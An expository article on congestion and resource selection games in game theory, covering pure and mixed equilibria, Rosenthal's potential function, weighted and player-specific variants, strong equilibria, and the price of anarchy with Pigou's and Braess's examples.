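# Resource selection and congestion games: equilibria, the price of anarchy and incomplete information

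## What are congestion games and resource selection games?

A congestion game is a standard model in game theory, which studies situations where each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Participants share resources that usually get worse with use. A road slows as cars join it, a server falls behind as jobs arrive, and a radio channel fills with interference. Each participant chooses what to use and tries to minimize their own cost, and no central authority assigns places. In a resource selection game, the simplest kind, each participant picks exactly one resource, such as one road out of several. Economists, traffic engineers and computer scientists have mostly asked whether selfish choices settle into a stable pattern and, if so, how much worse that pattern is than what a planner could arrange.

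### Players, resources and loads

A congestion game has a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n, and a finite set of resources. Each player has a list of available strategies, each of which is a set of resources. On a road map, the resources are stretches of road, and a strategy is a route, the set of stretches a driver takes from home to work. Drivers who start from different places can have different lists, but their routes can still overlap, for example on a bridge.

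Once everybody has chosen, count the players whose strategy includes resource r. That number is the load on r, or n_r for short. Each resource also has a cost function c_r, where c_r(k) is the cost to each user when the load is k. (Writers on routing usually call it latency.) A player adds up the costs of the resources in the chosen strategy:

cost to player i = the sum of c_r(n_r) over every resource r in player i's strategy

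The load on a resource is the number of players using it, so the delay on the bridge depends only on how many drivers are on it and is the same for all of them. Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, points out that costs need not rise with the load and may be negative, so the model also fits resources that get better as more players use them. Most work on roads and servers assumes that a cost never falls as the load grows.

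A resource selection game is a congestion game in which every strategy contains a single resource. *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007) defines it by a set of players, a set of resources and, for each resource, a positive cost function that never decreases as load rises. Each player may pick any resource and incurs its cost at the resulting load. Some authors call this a "simple congestion game" and others a "singleton congestion game". An example is drivers choosing among several parallel roads between two towns, with no junctions on the way.

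### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers make the same trip each morning and can take road A or road B. Road A costs k to each driver when k drivers use it. Road B is longer and costs k + 2.

A best response is a choice that minimizes a player's cost, given what the others have chosen. Suppose that a of the other three drivers are on A and the remaining 3 − a are on B. The fourth driver's cost would be a + 1 on A and (3 − a) + 1 + 2 = 6 − a on B. Road A is therefore the best response when zero, one or two of the others are on it, and B is the best response when all three are on A.

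In a pure Nash equilibrium, players choose without randomising and none can gain by deviating alone, so each is playing a best response. The players can split between the two roads in five ways, and only one of these splits is an equilibrium.

| On A | On B | Each pays on A | Each pays on B | Total | Does anyone gain by moving alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | – | 16 | Yes: from A to B, paying 3 instead of 4 |
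| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 | No: a move in either direction costs 4 instead of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | Yes: from B to A, paying 3 instead of 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 16 | Yes: from B to A, paying 2 instead of 5 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 6 | 24 | Yes: from B to A, paying 1 instead of 6 |

With three drivers on A and one on B, every driver has a cost of 3. A driver who moves from A to B becomes the second there and has a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. If the driver on B moves to A, they become the fourth there and also have a cost of 4. The game has four pure equilibria, all with this split, because any of the four drivers can be the one on B.

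The social cost is the sum of all the players' costs. At the equilibrium it is 12, and no other split does better, so selfish choice does not raise the social cost in this game. The even split also totals 12, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver on B can save 1 by moving to A. The driver who moves considers only this saving. The move also adds 1 to the cost of each of the two drivers already on A and takes 1 off the cost of the driver left on B, so the total stays the same.

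Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, and in a mixed Nash equilibrium no player can lower their expected cost by changing only their own strategy. Suppose each driver takes A with the same probability p. A driver on A then expects 3p others there and has an expected cost of 1 + 3p, while the expected cost of B is 3 + 3(1 − p). Drivers randomise between the roads only if these costs are equal, so 1 + 3p = 6 − 3p, and p is 5/6. Each driver's expected cost is then 3.5, and the expected total is 14. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, prove that a resource selection game with two or more players and strictly increasing costs has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same strategy.

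The randomness is perhaps best read as four interchangeable drivers having no way to agree on who takes B. They do worse as a result, because all four end up on A on about 48% of mornings, while three take A and one takes B on only about 39%.

### When each driver is too small to matter

The four-driver game is atomic, which means that it has finitely many players and each of them affects the load. City traffic has so many drivers that one more or less makes no visible difference, so theorists model it as a nonatomic game, with a continuum of players who are each negligible. Traffic can then divide in any proportion.

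Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, a paper for British road engineers, set out the equilibrium condition for this case. He wanted to predict how traffic would spread over alternative routes after a road improvement. The usual practice was to guess the speeds on the new roads and send every vehicle by the quickest route, which ignored the vehicles' own effect on speeds. Wardrop's first criterion is that journey times are equal on all the routes in use, and less than a single vehicle would take on any unused route. He thought this "quite a likely one in practice" because traffic should settle where no driver can save time by switching, though he granted that drivers also care about the state of the road and their comfort. His second criterion is that the average journey time is as low as possible.

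*Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) gives the modern form of Wardrop's first principle. Traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium when, for every origin and destination, each route that carries traffic between them costs no more than any other route connecting them.

If four units of divisible traffic use the two roads, with x on A and 4 − x on B, the costs are equal when x = (4 − x) + 2. This gives x = 3, so the equilibrium is again three on A and one on B, at a cost of 3. An atomic driver who switches adds a whole unit to the new road and faces a cost of 4, whereas a negligible driver faces a cost of 3 on either road and is indifferent between them. Divisible traffic can also achieve a lower total cost than four whole drivers can. With 2.5 units on A and 1.5 on B, the total falls from 12 to 11.5, so Wardrop's two criteria give different answers.

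Adding a fifth driver shows that atomic equilibria do not always equalise costs. With four drivers on A and one on B, the costs are 4 and 3, and nobody gains by moving, since a driver who left A would face a cost of 4 on B. With three on A and two on B, the costs are 3 and 4, and again nobody gains by moving. The total cost is 19 in the first case and 17 in the second, but the highest cost any driver faces is 4 in both. Ashlagi and colleagues prove in their 2007 paper that all pure equilibria of a resource selection game have the same highest cost. Five units of divisible traffic would settle at 3.5 on A and 1.5 on B, with everyone facing a cost of 3.5. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that, in network games, the Nash equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

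Several variants relax the basic definition:

- In a weighted game, players add different amounts to the load, as a lorry and a motorcycle do.
- With player-specific costs, two players on the same resource at the same load may pay different amounts.
- In an atomic splittable game, a large player such as a haulage firm can divide its traffic among several routes.

### Where the models came from and what they describe

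The two-road example is older than the theory of congestion games. In the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same points and argued that a well-chosen tax on one of them could leave travellers better off. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou used the roads to illustrate his claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, rather than to study traffic. Frank Knight refuted the claim in 1924, and Pigou dropped the roads from later editions. Transport economists returned to the example in the 1950s, perhaps because a widely used collection had reprinted Knight's article in 1952.

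Wardrop's paper came out the same year, and Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten turned the equilibrium into an optimisation problem in 1956. Transport planners have since used models of this kind to predict commuters' routes, set tolls and decide where to add capacity.

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the general atomic model in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973). He proved that every such game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, using what game theorists now call a potential function.

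The computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper motivated by the internet, study agents who each send some amount of traffic over one of several identical parallel links. The delay on a link equals the traffic on it. They note that this is the same problem as allocating tasks of different lengths to identical machines, so the model is a weighted resource selection game that describes servers as well as cables. They asked how much worse the worst equilibrium can be than the best possible outcome, a ratio now called the price of anarchy. They measured social cost by the load on the fullest link, not the sum of everyone's costs. This choice can matter even with four drivers. The three-and-one split and the even split both have a total cost of 12, but the highest individual cost is 3 in the first and 4 in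 the second.

Congestion games also model wireless networks. *Spectrum Sharing as Spatial Congestion Games* (2010) lists earlier uses of the model for choosing a WiFi access point and for networks of surveillance cameras, then describes where the classical version fails. Two devices on the same channel interfere only if they are close enough to each other, so a user's cost depends on who the other users are and not just on how many there are. The paper handles this with a graph that records which users interfere with each other.

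The players in a congestion game can be animals. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) discusses an experiment in which Milinsky fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish split between the ends in proportion to the food arriving at each, so none could have eaten faster by switching ends.

### What the players are supposed to know

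To stay at an equilibrium, a driver needs to know only the cost of the current road and roughly what the other road would cost with one more car on it. Working out the equilibrium before anyone sets off requires far more information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou include this broader knowledge in their definition of Nash equilibrium, which supposes that each agent is "aware of the situation facing all other agents".

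In the two-road example, the classical model assumes that every driver knows both cost functions, knows that there are four drivers, and knows that the others also want only to lower their own cost. It also assumes that each driver knows the others know all this. But this knowledge doesn't determine which of them should take B. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank--Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann on this difficulty, saying it is unclear how players would reach an equilibrium or select one out of several.

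Each of these assumptions fails in some settings. The same 2026 paper allows for players whose available strategies are private. In *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026), players know how many players there are and which strategies everyone has, but after each round they see the costs and loads of only the resources they just used. The number of players may be the easiest assumption to get wrong. If three drivers set out and all take A, each has a cost of 3, and none gains by switching to B, which would also cost 3. If four set out and all take A, each has a cost of 4 and would do better alone on B. A driver who doesn't know whether there are three or four drivers therefore doesn't know whether anyone needs to take B.

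## Does a pure equilibrium always exist?

Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, whatever its cost functions, as long as all players add the same amount to the load and face the same costs. Many other games have none. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Rosenthal's proof that a congestion game always has a pure equilibrium takes only a few lines, and the easiest way to see why the result fails in some variants of the model is to find the line that no longer holds.

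### Rosenthal's potential

For each resource, add the costs at loads of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the current load. Then add up these sums:

Φ = the sum, over every resource r, of c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)

The potential Φ is 9 when three of the four drivers take A and one takes B, since road A contributes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and road B contributes 3. It is 10 if all four take A or if they split evenly, 13 if only one takes A, and 18 if none do. The equilibrium, with three drivers on A, therefore has the lowest potential.

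Suppose now that player i switches from strategy S to strategy T and nobody else moves.

1. A resource in both S and T, or in neither, keeps the same load. Its part of Φ stays the same, and so does anything player i pays there.
2. A resource in S but not in T loses one user. Its sum loses the last term, c_r(n_r), which is what player i was paying there.
3. A resource in T but not in S gains one user. Its sum gains the term c_r(n_r + 1), which is what player i now pays there.

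So Φ changes by the costs player i takes on minus the costs player i leaves behind, which is the change in player i's own cost. For example, if the driver on B moves to A, that driver's cost rises from 3 to 4 and Φ rises from 9 to 10.

Φ is also the total cost if players arrive one at a time and each incurs the cost at the load on arrival, counting themselves. The order of arrival doesn't change this total, because the third player to arrive on a road incurs c_r(3) whoever that is. Any player can therefore be treated as the last to arrive, and the last player's cost on arrival is exactly their cost in the game.

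The players have finitely many combinations of strategies, so some combination has the lowest Φ. No player can lower their own cost there by switching strategy alone, since that would also lower Φ, so the combination is a pure equilibrium. This holds even if costs don't rise with the load or aren't positive.

The potential Φ also gives the finite improvement property. If players move one at a time, and only when moving lowers their own cost, every move lowers Φ. No combination of choices can then repeat, so the moves must eventually stop, though this may take a very long time. They can stop only where nobody can improve, which is an equilibrium. If players move simultaneously, the moves may never stop. For example, if all four drivers start on A and respond at once, they all switch to B, find it worse, and all switch back.

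The potential differs from the social cost, which is the same at the three-and-one split and the even split. At an equilibrium, no single player can lower the potential by switching, but another outcome may have a lower potential. Suppose two travellers can each take taxi A, which costs 4, or taxi B, which costs 6, and they split the fare if they choose the same one. Both taking A is an equilibrium in which each pays 2, with Φ = 4 + 2 = 6. Both taking B is also an equilibrium, because each pays 3 and would pay 4 alone in A, but its potential is higher, with Φ = 6 + 3 = 9.

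For divisible traffic, the potential uses areas under the cost curves instead of sums. With x units on A and 4 − x on B, it is x²/2 + (4 − x)²/2 + 2(4 − x), which is lowest at x = 3, the Wardrop equilibrium. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten formulated this minimisation problem.

### Which games have an exact potential?

An exact potential is any function of all the players' choices that, like Φ, changes by exactly a player's change in cost when that player alone moves. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if it is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that relabeling its players and strategies turns it into one.

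They also gave a test, which Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011) use in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*. It considers cycles in which two players take turns changing strategy and are back where they started after four moves. The game has an exact potential if and only if the changes in the movers' own costs sum to zero over every such cycle. Matching pennies fails this test because each of the four moves can turn the mover from a loser into a winner.

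The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential, which is perhaps surprising for a game without roads or servers. Two suspects can each stay silent or confess. Each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Confessing therefore shortens a suspect's sentence by one year, whatever the other does, so an exact potential P is 2 when neither confesses, 1 when one does and 0 when both do.

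The first step in turning such a game into a congestion game is to write each player's cost as P, which is the same for everybody, plus an amount D that depends only on what the others do. This is possible because a player's cost and P change by the same amount when that player moves alone, so the difference between them cannot depend on the player's own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, D is −1 if the other suspect stays silent and 2 if the other confesses.

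The construction has a set of resources for each part:

- **The common part.** Create one resource for every combination of strategies. A player uses all the resources whose combination includes the strategy they are playing. Only the resource for the combination actually played then has every player on it. Let it cost P with all the players on it and nothing with fewer.
- **The individual part.** For each player, create one resource for every combination of the others' strategies. That player always uses all of them. Each other player uses such a resource only when *not* playing the strategy it lists for them. The player is then alone on exactly one of these resources, the one that matches what the others are doing. Let it cost D with one user and nothing with more.

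Each player's total cost is P + D, which equals their cost in the original game. The prisoner's dilemma needs eight resources. When both suspects stay silent, each has a cost of 2 from the shared resource and −1 from the one they use alone, for a total of one year.

The resources in this construction are artificial, and some of their costs are negative. In 2013, however, Milchtaich used a variant of the proof to show that the resources can be the edges of a network, some of them open to only one player, where each strategy is a route and no cost falls as the load rises. All of a player's routes have the same number of edges, so adding a large enough constant to the cost of every edge makes all the costs positive without changing anybody's incentives. Restricting the model to such networks therefore excludes no game with an exact potential, up to the added constant.

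### When each player picks one resource

In a resource selection game with non-decreasing costs, the highest cost is the same in every pure equilibrium, as it was for the five drivers on two roads. Ashlagi and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose, to the contrary, that equilibrium z has a higher maximum cost than equilibrium y. Let k be a resource whose users in z have that maximum cost. This cost is higher than any player's cost in y, and costs never fall with load, so k must have more users in z than in y. Both equilibria have the same number of players, so some other resource k′ must have fewer users in z than in y. If a player in z moved from k to k′, the load on k′ would be at most its load in y. The player's new cost would then be at most the maximum in y, which is less than the maximum in z. The player would gain by moving, so z is not an equilibrium.

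The two-taxi example shows that the result needs non-decreasing costs. Sharing a taxi lowers each rider's cost, and the two equilibria have highest costs of 2 and 3.

Ashlagi and colleagues also observe that an equilibrium of this kind among n − 1 players remains an equilibrium when another player joins and takes the resource with the lowest cost, counting their own effect on the load. Players on other resources have no new reason to move. Players on the newcomer's resource now have the same cost as the newcomer, so they cannot do better elsewhere either. No player has a higher cost than the newcomer. On the two roads, the first two drivers take A, the third is indifferent between the roads, and the fourth takes whichever road the third did not. This gives another proof of existence, without a potential function, but it assumes that a resource has the same cost for everyone on it.

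### When players disagree about costs

Players may face different costs for the same resource, as when one driver minds a toll more than another does. Milchtaich (1996) studied games with such player-specific costs in which each player still chooses only one resource. These games generally have no exact potential, but he proved that they always have a pure equilibrium if no player's cost falls as the load rises. (He worked with payoffs that fall with crowding, which is equivalent.)

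His proof also adds players one at a time, but now a new player can cause an existing player to move. The new player takes their best resource, which then has one more user than before. If one of its other users would then rather leave, that user moves to their own best resource. The first resource returns to its old load, and the second has the extra user. This can set off a chain of moves, but only one resource has an extra user at any moment.

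When a player moves, the resource they choose has the extra user on it and every other resource is at its original load. Later moves never make the chosen resource more crowded or bring any other resource below its original load, so each player moves at most once and the chain ends. Players who never moved, and whose resource is back at its original load, also stay, because their alternatives are at least as crowded as before. Building the equilibrium takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps for n players.

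Improving moves are no longer guaranteed to stop. Suppose there are three drivers and three roads, and each driver has a favourite road and a fallback. A favourite costs 1 alone and 4 if shared, a fallback costs 2 alone and 3 if shared, and the remaining road always costs 5. Ana's favourite is road 3 and her fallback is road 2. Ben's favourite is road 1 and his fallback is road 3. Cleo's favourite is road 2 and her fallback is road 1. These costs rank each driver's options in the same order as the payoffs in Milchtaich's example, and every move below is a best response.

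| Ana's road | Ben's road | Cleo's road | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Ana goes to 3, and her cost falls from 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Ben goes to 3, and his cost falls from 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Cleo goes to 2, and her cost falls from 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Ana goes to 2, and her cost falls from 4 to 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Ben goes to 1, and his cost falls from 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Cleo goes to 1, and her cost falls from 4 to 3 |

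Cleo's move brings back the first row. Yet the game has an equilibrium in which all three drivers are alone on their favourite roads, and another in which they are alone on their fallbacks. The cycle also depends on the order of moves. If Ben moves before Ana in the first row, he goes to road 3 and everybody is on a fallback. If Cleo moves before Ben in the second row, she goes to road 2 and everybody is on a favourite. Milchtaich proved that from any starting point at least one sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the players reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

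Best responses can cycle only if there are at least three players and three resources. With only two resources, any sequence of moves must end if each move lowers the cost of the player who makes it.

The theorem depends on every player disliking crowds. Milchtaich and Zalkind, in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, consider two identical resources and two players, one who wants company and one who wants to be alone. This is matching pennies again, so it has no pure equilibrium. Adding a second player who wants to be alone creates one, in which the company-seeker shares a resource with one crowd-avoider and the other crowd-avoider is alone. Neither of the two who share would gain by moving, because each would still be one of two. With a third crowd-avoider, there is no pure equilibrium.

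A pure equilibrium may also fail to exist when players choose more than one resource. Milchtaich's 2013 paper shows that every finite game can be represented as a network routing game with player-specific costs, including matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. According to *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024), Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that an equilibrium still exists when each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. Roughly, this means that a player can swap the chosen resources one at a time, as when a job needs any three of ten servers.

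### When players differ in size

In a weighted game, a lorry may add 2 to the load where a motorcycle adds 1. Everybody on a resource again faces the same cost, but the picture of players arriving one at a time no longer works in general. Suppose each arrival adds to a running total its weight times the cost at the load after it arrives. If the cost equals the load, the total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 when the motorcycle arrives first and 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 when the lorry does. But if the cost is the square of the load, the totals are 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 and 2 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 17. The total now depends on the order of arrival, so it cannot serve as a potential.

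The order never matters when costs are affine, meaning a constant plus a fixed amount per unit of load. The total bill is then an exact potential for the game in which each player's cost is multiplied by their weight. This scaling does not change anyone's best choice, so the original game has the same equilibria, and at least one of them is pure. Fotakis and colleagues found a potential for affine costs, and Harks and colleagues later proved that if a set of cost functions contains even one that is not affine, some weighted game built from that set has no exact potential.

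A game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium, as the games with player-specific costs show. But a game with weighted players can have neither. The smallest such game in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) has only two players. Suppose there are four links, where L1 and L2 cost 9 times the load, and Q1 and Q2 cost twice the square of the load. The lorry must take either L1 and Q1 or L2 and Q2. The motorcycle must take either L1 and Q2 or L2 and Q1.

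| Lorry takes | Motorcycle takes | Lorry pays | Motorcycle pays | Who gains by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Q1 | L1, Q2 | 35 | 29 | The motorcycle, which would pay 27 |
| L1, Q1 | L2, Q1 | 36 | 27 | The lorry, which would pay 35 |
| L2, Q2 | L2, Q1 | 35 | 29 | The motorcycle, which would pay 27 |
| L2, Q2 | L1, Q2 | 36 | 27 | The lorry, which would pay 35 |

Whichever routes they choose, the two vehicles share exactly one link. The lorry does better if the shared link is an L link, and the motorcycle does better if it is a Q link. Either vehicle can change the type of shared link by switching routes, so one of them always has a reason to switch. The only equilibrium is mixed, and in it each vehicle takes each of its two routes with probability 1/2.

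Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, worked out which sets of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in every weighted game. With three or more players, either every cost must be affine, or every cost must have the form a·e^(φx) + b, where x is the load and φ is the same on all resources. With two players the condition is looser. Each cost must be monotonic, and any two that are not constant must be the same function up to scaling and adding a constant. The game with the lorry and the motorcycle fails this condition because 2x² cannot be turned into 9x by scaling and adding a constant.

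A pure equilibrium can also fail to exist with cost functions used in practice. Harks and Klimm note that traffic engineers most often use a fourth-power cost function, which the US Bureau of Public Roads proposed. Some three-player weighted game with those costs has no pure equilibrium, and the same is true of a standard formula for queueing delay in telecommunications. Harks and Klimm suggest that such results may help explain unstable traffic patterns. That may be too strong a claim for a city, where no vehicle is a large share of the traffic, but it is more plausible for a network with a few big users.

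In the game with the lorry and the motorcycle, the lorry saves only 1 out of 36 by switching and the motorcycle only 2 out of 29. This suggests looking for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut their cost by more than some factor α. Christodoulou and colleagues report that, with quadratic costs, some games have no approximate equilibrium for any α below about 1.054. For polynomial costs of degree d, earlier work had shown that one always exists with α = d, and Christodoulou and colleagues proved that some games need a factor of at least about √d / ln d. With arbitrary non-decreasing costs and n players, α = n is always enough. They also proved that deciding whether a given weighted game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-complete for factors below these lower bounds, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

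A pure equilibrium always exists when weighted players each choose one resource and share the same non-decreasing costs. If, for example, a player paying 10 moves to a resource where they will pay 8, everybody on that resource then pays 8, and nobody on the old one pays more than before. Players paying more than 10 see no change, and at least one fewer player pays 10. The list of all the players' costs, sorted from highest to lowest, therefore moves earlier in dictionary order. Since there are only finitely many ways to assign players to resources, such moves must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. Dictionary order acts as a potential here, although it does not measure how much the mover saved.

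Combining weights with player-specific costs can leave a game without a pure equilibrium even then. Milchtaich's 1996 paper gives an example with three resources and three players of weights 1, 2 and 3. Each player has only two resources worth considering, left and right, and always does best by choosing the opposite side from the player before them in a circle. Three players cannot all do this at once, so at least one always gains by switching. Milchtaich concludes that fish that differ only in which food they like can always divide themselves stably among feeding places, but fish that also differ in how fast they eat may have no stable division if there are more than two places.

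### When groups can move together

In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their own cost by switching alone. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can lower every member's cost by changing their choices together. A congestion game need not have a strong equilibrium. For example, the only pure Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both suspects to confess, but both would do better if they switched to silence together.

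In resource selection games with non-decreasing costs, every pure Nash equilibrium is strong. Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone proved this, and Milchtaich and Zalkind use a similar short argument. Suppose that a group moves from an equilibrium and every member gains. If some resource ended up with more users than before, a member who moved there would also have gained by moving alone, since costs are non-decreasing, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no load rises, and since the number of players is the same, no load falls. The members have only exchanged places, so the sum of their costs is unchanged and they cannot all have gained.

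A stable outcome may not exist if groups will also move when one member gains and no other member loses, a case Feldman and Tennenholtz consider in *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*. Take three players and two identical resources that cost each user 1, 2 or 3 at loads of 1, 2 and 3. At equilibrium, two players share a resource at a cost of 2 each, while the third has a cost of 1. One of the pair can join the third player and still have a cost of 2, which cuts the former partner's cost to 1. The third player's cost doubles, but that player isn't in the group. The new pair can then do the same, so no outcome is stable in this stricter sense. Feldman and Tennenholtz prove that, with identical resources and strictly increasing costs, a stable outcome always exists if the players are divided into fixed, separate groups and only those groups can act together.

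## How far can an equilibrium fall short of the best outcome?

The price of anarchy is the social cost of a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome. The price of stability is the same ratio for the game's best equilibrium. Both ratios are at least 1. The price of anarchy is relevant when nobody can influence which equilibrium the players reach. If somebody can suggest an equilibrium to them, the price of stability is relevant, because no player gains by being the only one to ignore the suggestion.

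With five drivers on the two roads, the pure equilibria have total costs of 19 and 17. No split costs less than 17, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 19/17, or about 1.12, and the price of stability is 1. In the two-taxi game, the pure equilibria cost 6 and 4, so the price of anarchy is 1.5 and the price of stability is 1. Researchers usually look for the highest ratio in a class of games, such as those with affine costs. This worst-case ratio does not measure the loss on real roads.

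### What counts as social cost

In 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined the social cost as the expected load on the fullest link. Suppose two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and each tosses a coin to choose. This is an equilibrium, because the other agent is equally likely to be on either link. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the fullest link is 1.5, compared with 1 if they use separate links, a ratio of 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this is the worst ratio for two identical links, whatever the number of agents and the amounts they send. If the two links have different speeds, the worst ratio is at least 1.618.

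With m agents and m identical links, choosing at random is like throwing m balls into m bins. The expected number in the fullest bin grows like log m / log log m, so the ratio grows slowly but without limit. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) proved in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* that it grows slightly faster when links differ in speed, like log m / log log log m.

Individual agents do much better than this suggests. In equilibrium, an agent's expected cost is at most the average of its expected costs on the m links, which is its own traffic plus 1/m of everyone else's. In the best outcome, the fullest link carries at least 1/m of all the traffic and at least as much as the largest agent sends. So no agent's expected cost is more than 2 − 1/m times the optimum. In the random equilibrium with m equal agents, each agent's expected cost is exactly 2 − 1/m, compared with 1 if each had a separate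 link. If the social cost is the sum of the agents' costs, the ratio for this equilibrium stays below 2 for any number of links.

The measure also matters when nobody randomises. Suppose two servers have to run two jobs of length 2 and two jobs of length 1, and each job's cost is the total length of the jobs on its server. Putting the two long jobs on one server and the two short jobs on the other is an equilibrium, because a long job that moved would still have a cost of 4.

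| Social cost | Long jobs together | One long and one short job on each server | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the fuller server | 4 | 3 | 4/3 |
| Sum of the squared loads | 20 | 18 | 10/9 |
| Sum of the four jobs' costs | 12 | 12 | 1 |

According to Gairing's *Selfish Routing in Networks* (2006), the load on the fullest link in a pure equilibrium on m identical links is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the smallest possible maximum load. For two links this bound is 4/3, which the example reaches. For the sum of the squared loads, which equals the sum of the jobs' costs weighted by their lengths, the worst ratio is 9/8. Later papers on congestion games mostly use the sum of all players' costs.

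### Pigou's roads and Braess's network

The standard version of Pigou's example has one unit of divisible traffic and two roads between the same towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. The narrow road is quicker as long as anybody is on the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and the trip takes an hour.

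A planner would minimise the total travel time, x² + (1 − x), by setting x = 1/2. Half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The drivers whom the planner moves to the wide road take an hour, as they did at equilibrium, but any of them could save time by moving back. All the equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same social cost, so the price of stability of this game is also 4/3.

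In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from S to T, through either U or V. The roads from S to U and from V to T are narrow, and each takes time x when x units use it. The roads from S to V and from U to T are wide and always take time 1. By symmetry, half the traffic goes each way, and every trip takes time 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

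Adding a free road from U to V lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. At the old loads this route would cost 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so drivers switch to it. Once everyone switches, both narrow roads carry the full unit and the trip costs 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody gains by going back, because each old route now also costs 1 + 1 = 2. The best outcome is still 1.5, which requires drivers to ignore the new road, so the ratio is again 4/3.

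Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, cite Milchtaich's theorem that in a network of two-way roads with one origin and one destination, the paradox is possible if and only if the network is not series-parallel. A series-parallel network is built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. A nonatomic resource selection game corresponds to parallel roads between two towns, which form a series-parallel network. The paradox cannot occur there because a new road can only draw traffic off the old ones.

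### Why affine costs never do worse than 4/3

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in nonatomic games with affine costs, whatever the network. A short proof, in the style of a later one by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, compares the equilibrium loads x_r with the loads y_r of any other outcome.

1. Freeze the cost of every resource at its equilibrium level, c_r(x_r). At these costs every driver is already on a cheapest route, so sending them all along their routes in the other outcome cannot lower the total. The sum of x_r·c_r(x_r) is therefore at most the sum of y_r·c_r(x_r).
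2. If the cost of resource r is a_r·x + b_r, then y_r·c_r(x_r) equals y_r·c_r(y_r) + a_r·y_r(x_r − y_r). The first part is what the resource contributes to the social cost of the other outcome.
3. The product y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, so it is at most x²/4. The second part is therefore at most a quarter of a_r·x_r², and so at most a quarter of x_r·c_r(x_r).
4. Adding up over all the resources, the equilibrium's social cost is at most the other outcome's social cost plus a quarter of its own. Three quarters of the equilibrium's cost is therefore at most the cost of any other outcome, which gives the ratio 4/3.

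On Pigou's narrow road, the load is 1 in equilibrium and 1/2 in the best outcome, so step 3 holds with equality. The argument does not depend on the network's layout, so equilibria in larger networks can fall no further short of the best outcome than they can on two parallel roads.

Steeper costs raise the ratio. If the costs are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients, the worst ratio is

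1 / (1 − d·(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d))

Cheng and Jiang give a proof for every d. The formula gives 4/3 for d = 1, about 1.63 for d = 2, 1.90 for d = 3 and 2.15 for d = 4, which is the degree of the function that traffic engineers use most often. For large d, the value grows like d / ln d.

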